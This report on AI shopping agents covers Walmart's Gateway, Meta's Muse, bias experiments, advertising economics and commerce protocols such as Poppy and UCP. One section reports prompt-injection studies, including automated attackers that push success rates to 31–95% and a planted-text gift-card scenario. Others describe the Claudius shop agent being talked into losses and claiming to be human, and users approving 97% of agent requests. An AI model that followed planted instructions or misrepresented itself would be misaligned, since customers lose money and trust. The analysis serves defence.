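| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 8.0% |
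| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, 12.9% is about $17. Claude Sonnet's numbers are lower partly because it reacts strongly to price, since it responded fairly well to several of these sentences when the prices were equal.

If 10,000 people really did buy the headphones, that is some evidence that they work, and a person might reasonably pay a little more for them. But in the last row, both products had the same return rate, 1 in 10, and GPT-4o accepted a 22% higher price for the one whose listing described it more positively.

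GPT-4o is an old model, and the other six don't include the current leaders. Buecheler and colleagues also used only two kinds of product and offered only two choices at a time. But they ran the same test on Jev, a different kind of model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Most of the sentences didn't affect Jev's choices, but it still accepted a price about 15% higher for the strongest claim of popularity. The effect of each sentence seems to vary a lot between models, so sellers and anyone trying to protect Muse's users would have to find out which ones work on Muse.

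The study also found a weaker preference for the first product. GPT-4o chose it in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence gave little basis for choosing. This matters for the Gateway because Walmart decides which product comes first.

Neither of Walmart's controls is much use here. An agent swayed by popularity claims as much as GPT-4o could buy the $80 coffee machine instead of the identical $70 one, since the price is only 14% higher. The order is under the $100 limit, and the customer sees a well-liked coffee machine at a plausible price and approves it.

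### Agents that traded with real money

Anthropic has run several trials in which its models traded real goods. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point Claudius insisted that it was a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

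Claudius improved within months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable by December 2025, but Claudius still ran into legal trouble and people could still manipulate it. The employees who got cheap tungsten did so by arguing with Claudius until it gave in, without having to hack anything.

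Claudius was mainly a seller, though. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to what a Walmart customer would do. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, mostly for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents haggled in a chat channel. No one could step in or approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

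The trial mostly went well. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard that he already had. The choice matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned. The $100 budget didn't prevent this mistake, but an approval request almost certainly would have, because he would have recognized the snowboard.

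Other losses in the trial were harder to see. Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of the market in which some employees had Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average than a Haiku buyer, and the median item cost $12. People with Haiku didn't notice. Deals made by Opus scored 4.05 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't get buyers a lower price.

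*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its participants could let either of two AI agents decide for them, one working from their written instructions and the other from data on their past choices. Among those for whom one agent matched their preferences more closely, 56% picked that agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

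Walmart has fixed prices, so an agent can't haggle there. But customers face the same difficulty, because although they can spot a duplicate snowboard, they can't tell when a better agent would have found the same item for less.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

Prompt injection could cost customers more money than an agent's poor product choices do. Published success rates for these attacks range from zero to over 90%, depending mostly on how hard the attacker tries.

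*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models more than 271,000 times. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Of these attacks, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

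In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models across 1,024 tasks, using planted instructions that a working browser agent had come across on real websites. (Several of the researchers work at Perplexity.) Unchanged, the instructions succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. The researchers then had an automated attacker revise the text in response to each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rate to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

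Many of those successful attacks changed only the agent's answer. To trigger a purchase, an attacker has to make the agent change something, such as a file or an account, and this was harder. With revised text, such attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, 28.5% against GPT-5.5 and 59–91% against the others.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much lower rates for Claude. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test 72 planted instructions ten times each on models using a browser. The instructions' goals included fraud and data theft. None of the 720 attempts worked on Sonnet 5 or two larger Claude models with Anthropic's automatic checker on, and about 0.09% worked on average without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% worked with OpenAI's automatic review and 19% without it.

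The two sets of results for Sonnet 5 are less contradictory than they look, because Trajectory Labs used fixed attacks that it had tuned on an older Claude model, while Chen and colleagues let the attacker practice on the model it was attacking. A thief who plants one line in a product review and leaves it there resembles the fixed attack. A criminal group with its own Muse account could practice until an attack worked, and then post it. Anthropic also paid for the comparison in which its models did best, and the tests left out some of the protections that both companies build into their browser products.

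These rates apply only to pages that contain planted text, and most pages don't, so the chance that a given order goes wrong this way is lower. But an attacker can post the same text in a thousand places, so even a 0.5% success rate may be worth the trouble.

A spending limit reduces how much the customer can lose to these attacks but doesn't prevent them. If planted text makes an agent order a $95 gift card, the order passes a $100 limit, and a second one may pass too if the limit applies to each order. The customer then loses $95 or $190, rather than as much as the card on file allows. Approval is a better defense in this case because a customer who asked for printer ink has a good chance of noticing a request to approve a gift card, if they read it.

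### Whether people read what they approve

The best numbers on this come from programming, where Claude Code has traditionally asked the user before running a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests. Techlicious gave a slightly lower figure, 93%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task, to see how often people catch a bad request. Partway through, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

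Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if a more careful study found a rate three times as high as 13.6%, most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

People probably read shopping requests more carefully than that. A household might order groceries once or twice a week, while a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. A request to pay $80 for a coffee machine is also easier to understand than a line of code, and the money is the customer's own. Claude Code users do push back on questions they care about. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, and a full shopping cart is more like one of those plans than like a single command.

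Approvals may work less well for groceries than for other purchases. A weekly order can have 40 items, and a customer who has approved 20 good orders in a row has little reason to read every line of the next. An agent could then switch the usual milk for a larger, more expensive carton without the customer noticing. If Meta and Walmart both ask for approval of the same order, the customer also has twice as many requests to click through, and may assume that the other company's request is the real check.

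No one seems to have tried Anthropic's experiment on shoppers. Researchers could easily do so by putting one wrong item in every tenth cart and counting how many shoppers catch it, both in carts of five items and in carts of forty.

### Which errors Walmart's controls catch

The table applies this evidence to a customer who either approves every order or lets the agent buy up to $100 without approval. The judgments about what people notice are estimates, because the direct evidence comes from programmers rather than shoppers.

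| The agent's mistake | Approving every order | A $100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| A $140 coffee machine | The customer will probably notice | Stops the agent from buying it alone |
| A $60 snowboard the customer already owns | The customer will almost certainly notice | Lets it through |
| An $18 filter that doesn't fit | Helps only if the customer checks the part number | Lets it through, at a cost of $18 |
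| One wrong item among 40 groceries | The customer will often miss it | Lets it through, usually at a small cost |
| An $80 machine when an equal one costs $70 | The customer has no way to tell | Lets it through |
| A $95 gift card ordered because of planted text | The customer will probably notice | Lets it through, but rules out a $500 card |

Approval is the stronger control, which supports Walmart's decision to make it the default. It also seems to match what most people want. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

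But attention is limited, so approving every order may not be the safest arrangement for someone who orders often. If the testers' results carry over even roughly, a customer who sees three requests a month will read them more carefully than one who sees thirty. A customer could let the agent reorder dish soap and paper towels without approval up to $50 and save their attention for larger orders. They would accept a few cheap mistakes, most of which they could return, and would be more likely to catch the expensive ones. This works much better if the limit turns out to apply per day or per month.

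A second program that checks each order could catch some of the problems that approvals and spending limits both miss. Shimizu and colleagues had a separate, cheaper model check before each purchase whether the product information settled the customer's main concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the customer. This stopped every purchase that the buying models would have made on weak evidence, and it interrupted the customer only about a quarter as often as asking every time. The test's design partly guaranteed this result, because the researchers had removed exactly the information that the checker looked for. They haven't tried the method in a real store.

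It helps that the checker is separate, because a model can follow a planted instruction during a task even when it can recognize the attack if asked. In tests by Chen and colleagues, in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model recognized the page as an attack when asked directly.

Walmart could run a check like this, since it may ask for confirmation even when an order is below the limit. It could easily flag a gift card or a second snowboard by comparing the order with the customer's history. But it usually doesn't see the customer's request, so it couldn't tell whether an $18 filter is the one the customer asked for. Meta does see the request, so Meta has to check for that mistake.

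## Do outside agents bring a store sales or cost it customers?

Even an agent that makes no mistakes could hurt the store it shops at. Optimists expect agents and AI assistants to send stores people who have already compared products and decided what to buy, while pessimists expect customers to stop dealing with stores directly. In the pessimistic case, a shopper would ask an assistant for detergent, the assistant would pick a retailer, and the retailer would only fill the order for the assistant's customer. The shopper wouldn't visit the store's pages, and so wouldn't see its advertisements or add a second item to the cart.

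In January 2026, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI and product design, called agents a "growth opportunity" and said that Walmart's approach would keep the company from being "invisible on the customer's journey", according to Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. Walmart had by then been selling inside ChatGPT for about two months, with poor results.

### Walmart's trial inside ChatGPT

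Walmart (2025) announced on October 14, 2025 that customers could soon buy its goods in ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. A shopper gave OpenAI their payment and delivery details and bought the product in the chat, without visiting Walmart's website. The plan covered clothing, packaged food, entertainment and goods from marketplace sellers but left out fresh food, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart inks partnership with OpenAI to sell products through ChatGPT*.

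The sales began in November with about 200,000 products, and Danker discussed the results with WIRED in March 2026. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, was three times lower when checkout took place inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's site.

Danker blamed Instant Checkout's design, which sold one item at a time. Shoppers feared they were "going to receive five boxes" when they wanted one, he said, as quoted in PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped*. People tend to fill a Walmart cart over several days, adding peanut butter on Monday, aluminum foil on Tuesday and a birthday present just before they pay. Instant Checkout didn't use that cart. It also couldn't suggest an HDMI cable to someone buying a television.

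The pattern of sales fits his explanation. Products that sold well tended to cost enough to avoid the extra fees on small orders, and more than half of the orders were for car, beauty, home management, hardware and tool products. Distrust may have mattered too, since shoppers had to give their payment details to OpenAI.

The "three times lower" figure is less precise than it sounds, because the coverage doesn't explain what counted as a visit in the chat, and Walmart seems to have compared different products rather than randomly assigning shoppers to each kind of checkout. Suppose 100 people follow a link to a drill on Walmart's site and six buy it. If 300 people tap an in-chat button because it is easier, and six buy the drill, the conversion rate is three times lower but Walmart sells just as many drills. Still, Walmart had the full data and called the experience "unsatisfying", so it probably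 saw a real problem.

### Sparky moves into ChatGPT

Goodwin reported in *Walmart* that OpenAI phased out Instant Checkout in favor of checkouts that merchants run themselves. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own assistant, Sparky, which was due to appear inside ChatGPT in the last week of March and inside Gemini a month later.

Danker described the new arrangement to investors in early March, in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). ChatGPT still decides whether to suggest a Walmart product. If the customer taps one, Sparky opens inside the chat and takes over. The customer is signed in to Walmart, so the item goes into their existing cart, and Sparky can suggest things to go with it. They can pay there or finish the order in Walmart's app the next day.

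Simeon Gutman, the Morgan Stanley analyst interviewing Danker, asked whether shopping inside ChatGPT was "disintermediation", meaning that another company comes between the store and its customer. Danker answered that it was "intermediation". That was a fair description of the new plan, because Sparky would choose which products to show and in what order, but it poorly described Instant Checkout, which Danker called "a very temporary moment in time".

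Walmart's agreement with Google already avoided part of the problem, because Gemini customers could fill a whole basket before paying. But *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini* (Kang, 2026) reports that the first version would leave out fresh and frozen food and marketplace goods. It therefore couldn't replace a weekly grocery order.

Among other retailers, Gap agreed to let customers buy directly in Gemini, while Shopify's merchants kept checkout on their own sites. Meta had given up checkout on Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites. So Walmart's experience wasn't unusual, though none of this shows that Sparky did better. Danker admitted that Sparky was slow and often gave weak answers, and Walmart doesn't seem to have published a conversion rate for Sparky inside ChatGPT.

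With the Gateway, Walmart gives up some of the control it had just regained. By Walmart's description, Muse talks to the customer and Sparky isn't part of the conversation. Walmart still chooses the search results, but it can't easily suggest a cable to someone who never sees its page. But Muse can build a cart, so the Gateway shouldn't repeat the five-boxes problem. The Gateway would work better still if Muse's cart included items the customer had already added by hand, but Walmart hasn't confirmed that it does.

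### Shoppers who arrive ready to buy

Walmart sounded much more positive in December 2026, when PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that people who come to Walmart through AI shopping agents are more likely to buy, and that many have made up their minds before they arrive. *AI Shopping Traffic Converts 74% Better Than Traditional Browsing* (Scott, 2026) makes a similar claim about the holiday season. The 74% figure seems to describe online shopping generally rather than Walmart, and it deserves some caution because its publisher, Foreign Policy Journal, is an unlikely original source for retail data.

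These reports don't contradict the ChatGPT trial, because they compare different groups of people.

| Finding | Shoppers measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One-third the conversion rate (March 2026) | People buying inside ChatGPT | People who clicked from ChatGPT to Walmart's site |
| Twice the rate of new customers (March 2026) | Shoppers from ChatGPT | Shoppers from search engines |
| 74% higher conversion (Thanksgiving 2026) | Visitors from AI tools | Visitors who browse in the usual way |
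| Higher conversion (December 2026) | People who reach Walmart through AI agents | Presumably Walmart's other shoppers |

The March and December conversion figures can both be true, because the March one concerns where people pay and the December one concerns who comes to the store. To use invented numbers, 3% of ordinary visits might end in a purchase, compared with 6% of visits from ChatGPT and only 2% of attempts to buy inside the chat.

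None of these figures clearly measures an agent that places orders on its own, and a conversion rate doesn't fit such an agent very well. Muse might search Walmart 40 times while comparing coffee machines for one customer, or contact Walmart only after choosing a machine. Its conversion rate would be low in the first case and close to 100% in the second, although Walmart sold one machine both times.

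### Why better conversion doesn't prove added sales

Suppose a customer used to visit Walmart's site four times before buying a vacuum cleaner. Now they compare vacuums in ChatGPT and visit Walmart once, to buy. Their conversion rate has risen from 25% to 100%, but Walmart has still sold only one vacuum cleaner. It has also lost three visits when the customer might have seen an advertisement or bought something else.

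Microsoft's figures for its Copilot assistant have the same problem. Microsoft found that conversion was 194% higher in shopping journeys that involved Copilot when the shopper clearly intended to buy. Such shoppers usually buy anyway, so a good comparison would need people with the same intention who didn't use Copilot.

The numbers for Sparky have this problem too. *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sparky users' average orders were about 35% larger than other customers'. By November, Walmart was crediting Sparky with a 40% increase in basket size, according to *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026). But Danker told investors that people use the search box mostly for groceries such as bananas and milk, while popular purchases through Sparky include tires. A customer who had already decided to buy four tires could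 therefore raise Sparky's average order size without being influenced by Sparky.

Some of Sparky's effect may be real. PYMNTS's *Walmart’s Secret Weapon Is the Boring Old Store* reported in May that Sparky's weekly users had more than doubled in a quarter. If Sparky had only attracted people who already spent a lot, the spending gap between its users and other shoppers would probably have narrowed as more ordinary shoppers joined. The gap seems to have widened slightly, though Walmart may not have measured it the same way both times. In any case, Sparky is Walmart's own agent and can recommend more Walmart products, and there is no particular reason for an outside agent to do that.

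#### Danker's case for added sales

Danker counts some sales through ChatGPT as "additive" because the customer hadn't set out to shop, an argument that doesn't depend on conversion. The two products that people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements. He guessed that many of these purchases began with a health question, such as what to know before taking a GLP-1 weight-loss drug. ChatGPT might mention that the person needs more protein, and Walmart could then offer some.

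These sales most likely came through Instant Checkout, although he attributed them to Sparky and Digital Commerce 360 repeated his statement. He was speaking about three weeks before Sparky's reported launch in ChatGPT, and PPC Land lists the same products among Instant Checkout's best sellers. Instant Checkout may therefore have brought Walmart some sales it wouldn't otherwise have made, even though it converted so badly.

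His evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Danker contrasted the supplements with the bananas, bread, milk and eggs that people buy through Walmart's search box. But the ChatGPT plan excluded fresh food at first, and few people would pay a small-order fee for one loaf of bread, so shoppers could hardly have bought their usual groceries there. Someone starting a weight-loss drug might also have bought protein powder at a Walmart store the following week anyway.

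The figure on new customers seems to be better evidence. ChatGPT brings Walmart new customers at about twice the rate that search engines do, which Danker attributes partly to the fact that heavy ChatGPT users aren't typical Walmart customers. A purchase by someone who has never shopped at Walmart is much more likely to be an added sale. But a high rate can still mean few people. If 20% of 1,000 buyers from ChatGPT are new and 10% of 100,000 buyers from search are, ChatGPT has brought 200 new customers and search has brought 10,000. (These numbers are invented, and Walmart doesn't seem to have published the real ones.)

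Agents that buy on their own may add less to sales than chat assistants do. Danker expects people to hand over what he calls chores, such as replacing detergent or buying the same butter every week, and to keep choosing clothes and furniture themselves. Millions of households already make those routine purchases at Walmart, so if Muse takes them over, Walmart will mostly be getting the same sales through a new channel.

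Walmart could still be right to admit Muse, even if sales don't grow from last year, because refusing it could lose orders. A customer who wants Muse to do the shopping may let it buy detergent at another store rather than go back to shopping by hand. An order that Walmart keeps by admitting Muse is worth as much as a new one, although it wouldn't show up as growth.

### What agents do to advertising income

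Stores earn money by selling advertising to brands and sellers. Someone who searches for "coffee machine" may see a sponsored machine at the top of the page, and its seller typically pays the store when the shopper clicks on it. If an agent does the shopping and skips sponsored products, the store earns nothing from them. If the agent opens every sponsored product to compare prices, sellers pay for clicks by a program that may buy something else, and they will probably offer less for advertising afterward.

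Amazon has far more advertising income to lose than Walmart. PPC Land put Amazon's advertising business at $69 billion, and according to EMARKETER, advertising made up more than 10% of Amazon's net revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Walmart's advertising business brought in $6.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to PPC Land. That was 46% more than the year before but less than 1% of Walmart's revenue.

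Advertising matters more to Walmart than its share of revenue suggests, because groceries earn very little profit per dollar of sales and showing an ad costs almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Walmart Highlights Higher-Income Growth as Lower-Income Shoppers Face Pressure* reported that advertising and membership fees together supplied nearly a third of Walmart's operating profit in one quarter. So Walmart, like Amazon, has a lot to lose, though Amazon's advertising business is more than ten times as large.

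An example shows what share of agent orders must be new to make up for lost advertising income. Suppose a store makes $3 of profit on the goods in an average online order and another $2 from advertisements, and that agents ignore advertisements. The store loses $2 on each order that an existing customer places through an agent instead. It gains $3 on each agent order that it wouldn't otherwise have had. The store earns more overall only if more than 40% of its agent orders are new. The table adds a store that earns $6 from advertisements per order, and a case in which the agent maker takes a $1 commission. All the amounts are invented.

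| Advertising profit per ordinary order | Share of agent orders that must be new, no commission | With a $1 commission |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 40% | 60% |
| $6 | 67% | 78% |

Amazon resembles the second store more than Walmart does. It also already sells to a very large share of American online shoppers, so an agent can bring it fewer new customers. These two facts explain much of why Amazon blocks agents that Walmart welcomes, even if both companies are right about their own interests. Amazon's security concerns may also be sincere.

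#### Selling places in the agent's list

Danker doesn't accept that agents will ignore advertising. When Gutman suggested that there might be no advertising if programs make the decisions, Danker answered that someone would still have to choose which products to show and in what order, and that this choice would take account of advertisers' needs "in exactly the same way".

He may be right that it would work. In experiments, AI shoppers often favored products near the top of a list, so a seller might well pay for first place in a list that only Muse reads. Walmart would then keep much of its advertising income.

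But if sellers could pay to rank higher, Manic's objection to Walmart's hidden rankings would be much more serious. The customer's agent would choose from a list shaped by advertising, and the customer wouldn't see a "sponsored" label unless Muse passed it on. Danker argues that Walmart has no reason to show irrelevant advertisements because they don't sell. Even so, a customer looking for a coffee machine could be offered the second-best one. Danker made that argument seven months before Walmart announced the Gateway, and Walmart doesn't seem to have said whether sellers can pay for a better place in its results.

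### Who might charge whom

Money could flow in several directions when an agent places an order, and the companies haven't settled on one.

The agent maker could charge the store. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, it said merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases, but what Walmart paid doesn't appear to be public. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions made through Muse. A store can accept a commission much more easily on an order it would never have had than on a household's regular groceries, which it used to sell without paying one.

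The agent maker could also sell advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and asked brands to commit at least $200,000. Target was among the first to take part. A coffee brand that now pays Walmart for a place in its search results might move that money to ChatGPT, where the customer decides what to buy. Walmart could lose advertising income and end up buying advertisements itself.

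Stores could instead charge agent makers for access, though the coverage of the Gateway mentions no such fee. A store that is essential to shoppers could probably demand one, but most stores aren't essential, because an agent can buy the detergent elsewhere.

A store that sells through an outside agent may also give up information about its customers. In *Chatbot Shopping* (Mackey, 2025), Luca Cian, a business professor at the University of Virginia, called Walmart's deal with OpenAI a "bold, strategic gamble" because retailers have long treated their purchase records as their most valuable possession. Walmart has since become more careful. Sparky keeps the customer signed in to Walmart's own system, and the Gateway is supposed to use the purchase history without handing it over.

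Danker believes AI assistants will recommend Walmart on its merits because they have to satisfy their users, who want low prices, fast delivery and a wide choice. His argument is reasonable as long as the company behind the assistant earns the same amount wherever the customer shops. If another store offers Meta 5% of each sale and Walmart offers 2%, Walmart may have to raise its offer or lose the order.

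### Analysts' reactions and the 2026 holiday season

Analysts have mostly judged Walmart's strategy rather than its results. David Bellinger of Mizuho thought the October tools should give people more confidence in buying through agents, according to KSL, but his published remarks include no estimate of extra sales. EMARKETER expected early movers such as Walmart to gain an outsize advantage even if adoption was slow. Gutman said one of Morgan Stanley's premises was that agents would expand the market. He was less sure about advertising and told Danker that the debate is usually inadequate on that point.

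The independent analyst Andrew Lipsman was more skeptical. In October 2025 he listed eight obstacles to shopping by agents, including people's wish to see their options before deciding and the conflicting interests of stores and AI companies. Walmart's trial in ChatGPT supports him on the first of these two, at least for the kind of checkout it tested.

Surveys from 2025 suggest that demand depends on what the agent offers. In YouGov polls cited by EMARKETER, 54% of American adults saw no need for an AI shopping assistant, but 42% said they would be at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy for them if it guaranteed the best price. Walmart competes on price, so it should do well with such an agent. Its advertising business would do badly, however, because sponsored listings would not influence an agent that always buys the cheapest suitable product.

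No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of 2026 holiday orders that agents placed. Scott's 74% describes how often visitors from AI tools bought something, and it would be the same whether those visitors made up 1% of shoppers or 30%.

Muse's early figures allow only a very rough estimate of agents' share of holiday orders. Roughly 2.5 million people had shopped with Muse by October. If each had made one purchase of $200, roughly the average Zuckerberg gave, they would have spent about $500 million at all stores combined in Muse's first seven weeks. Shoppers spent a record $7.1 billion online on Thanksgiving alone, according to Scott. Muse has grown since October, and some people probably bought more than once, but others may have "shopped" without buying anything. Unless Muse's use rose enormously in November, agents placed only a small share of holiday orders, and Walmart's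 share of those was smaller still because Muse joined the Gateway only days before Black Friday.

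## Which standard should agents and stores share?

Agents could shop at many more stores if their makers didn't have to connect them to each store separately. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) recounts an example from Google's engineers in which 50 AI services and 50 retailers need 2,500 connections if every pair builds its own. With a shared standard, each company builds its side once, for a total of 100 integrations.

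Companies have proposed many standards, and most do different jobs. A store needs to know which agent it is dealing with and what the customer has allowed it to do. The two sides also need a way to exchange requests and a procedure for turning them into a paid order. The independent tracker poppy.md groups the standards in roughly this way, though it describes the grouping as its own interpretation, with unclear boundaries between categories.

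| What the store and agent must settle | Main standards | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Web Bot Auth, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Not much, since both rely on the same kind of signature |
| What has the customer allowed? | Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy"), PACT | Yes |
| How do requests travel? | MCP, Agent2Agent (A2A) | Mostly not, since MCP calls tools and A2A lets two agents talk |
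| How do shopping and payment proceed? | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | UCP and ACP do, while AP2 can work with UCP |

One order can use a standard from every row. A signature shows that the visitor is Muse, Poppy shows that the customer let Muse place orders, MCP carries the requests, and UCP defines the cart and the checkout. Because MCP and UCP do different jobs, it makes little sense to ask whether one will beat the other. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

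Some rows still overlap. Poppy also requires agents to identify themselves, so a store that uses it with Visa's protocol may check the same agent twice. UCP has its own way of linking a customer's account, which Poppy also does.

### Poppy and PACT

Two of these standards were announced on the same day, October 6, 2026. Sierra, which sells companies AI agents that deal with their customers, announced Poppy with Meta. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names Walmart among the companies developing it, along with Shopify and Stripe. Decagon and Instinct announced PACT, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol, which also covers an agent's identity and what its customer has authorized.

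Poppy and PACT are the only agent-commerce protocols that clearly date from between May and October 2026. A longer list would have to include more general protocols, such as Agentic Resource Discovery, which came out that summer, according to *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026). People from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face designed the protocol to help agents find online services of any kind.

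PACT may not remain a rival to Poppy for long. Decagon has joined Poppy's working group, which is treating PACT as input for Poppy, and Instinct was a Poppy launch partner. poppy.md says PACT has stopped being a rival "at least on paper". That qualification is sensible, because a company can join a working group and still develop its own standard.

### One Poppy session

Suppose a customer has bought running shoes from a small online store and they are too tight. The customer asks Muse to exchange them for a larger size. If the store uses Poppy, the session goes roughly like this:

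1. Muse requests a file called `poppy.json` from a fixed address on the store's website. The file identifies the store and lists the permissions it offers and the ways to reach it, such as an MCP server or the store's own AI agent.
2. Muse looks up the sign-in server that the file names and checks that this server lists the store's domain in return. Without this check, a fake store could present a real store's sign-in page as its own.
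3. Muse starts as a guest. It can find out whether the store has the larger size and how exchanges work before anyone signs in.
4. To find the order, Muse needs the customer's account. The customer signs in through OAuth on the store's own page. A store can also let the agent sign in with the customer's credentials.
5. The customer decides what Muse may do. Read-only permission lets it see the order, and write permission lets it make the exchange.
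6. Muse arranges the exchange through whichever route the store offers. The session stays the same if Muse moves from the MCP server to the website, so the store can follow the whole visit. Muse keeps its access until the customer or the store revokes it.

The guest step would help with the privacy problem in Home Depot's condition, because a store can identify the agent before it knows who the customer is. The protocol also limits what stores can learn by comparing customer records. Eric Charles of the software company Datalayer, who built tools for the October draft, explains in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (2026) that each company gets a different identifier for the same person.

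poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) points out that the October draft had only two permission levels, read-only and write. Write permission was very broad, so a customer who wanted Muse to exchange a pair of shoes might also have let it change the delivery address.

Version 1.0 allows finer choices because each store can define its own permissions. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reproduces an example from the specification that has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and using saved addresses, and that marks changes to orders as irreversible. But a store can still offer one broad permission, which the customer must accept or refuse as a whole.

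### Version 1.0 and what it still lacks

Sierra released version 1.0 on November 13, according to the dates on its *Bret Taylor* page, which lists its co-founder's posts. It turned Poppy on for every Muse user and Shopify merchant. Muse now looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits. If a site publishes a Poppy file pointing to its MCP server, this could prevent a repeat of what happened on Loosemore's bin-collection site, where Muse ignored an MCP server and clicked through the pages.

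More than 100 companies are now design partners, meaning that they help develop and test the protocol. Far fewer have put it to use. Sierra named three besides Shopify:

- Mercury, a financial technology company, lets agents check balances and request payments, subject to the account's approval rules.
- Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and bookings but is still working on purchases that finish inside the conversation.
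- Synchrony, a consumer lender, seems only to be exploring what it could do.

Walmart wasn't on that list, so its support for Poppy doesn't mean that a Poppy agent can shop there.

On November 17, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and Mercury, and all four still used version 0.4. The specification treats 0.4 and 1.0 as incompatible, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use those files. Muse can presumably read 0.4, because otherwise turning Poppy on for its users would have achieved very little. Three stores are a tiny sample, and Shopify may have updated their files since. The number of Shopify files is also a poor measure of how many customers shop this way, because a merchant whose store publishes a file automatically may not know that it exists.

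Poppy also lacks three planned features. The first is push notifications, which would let a store notify Muse when the new shoes ship, so Muse wouldn't have to check.

The second is signed approvals, which would let a store check the customer's approval of an order without relying on Muse. The customer could also use a signed approval as evidence in a dispute.

The third is a payment tied to an approval. If the customer approved $80, a payment of $95 would fail. Charles describes an extension that is a step in this direction. The company proposes an exact action and numbers each revision of it, and the customer approves one revision. If the store then changes the price, the old approval no longer counts. These features would help shoppers more than most of what version 1.0 contains, because an unwanted charge is one of the worst things an agent can cause.

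### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and launched it on January 11, 2026. Home Depot and other companies endorsed it. UCP covers shopping from finding a product to tracking the order.

A store publishes a profile of what it supports, such as a catalog, a cart, checkout, discounts and loyalty benefits. The agent's request links to a similar profile for the agent. The store then uses only the features both sides support, choosing the newest version of each that they share. If a store has a loyalty program but the agent doesn't support that feature, the order can still go through, but the customer may miss a member discount.

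Google's example of a purchase is a $35 bouquet. The agent asks for a checkout session, and the price is sent as 3500 cents to avoid rounding errors. A discount code takes off 350 cents, which leaves $31.50. The store remains the merchant of record, so Home Depot could use UCP without giving up the role that Brown called key.

The first version of the Universal Commerce Protocol supported little more than checkout and payment. In his September slides, *Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026), Google's Amit Handa showed that later releases added carts, catalogs and account linking in April, and loyalty and local fulfillment in August. The slides also list groceries and fractional quantities, both of which stores will need if an agent is to buy 1.3 pounds of chicken.

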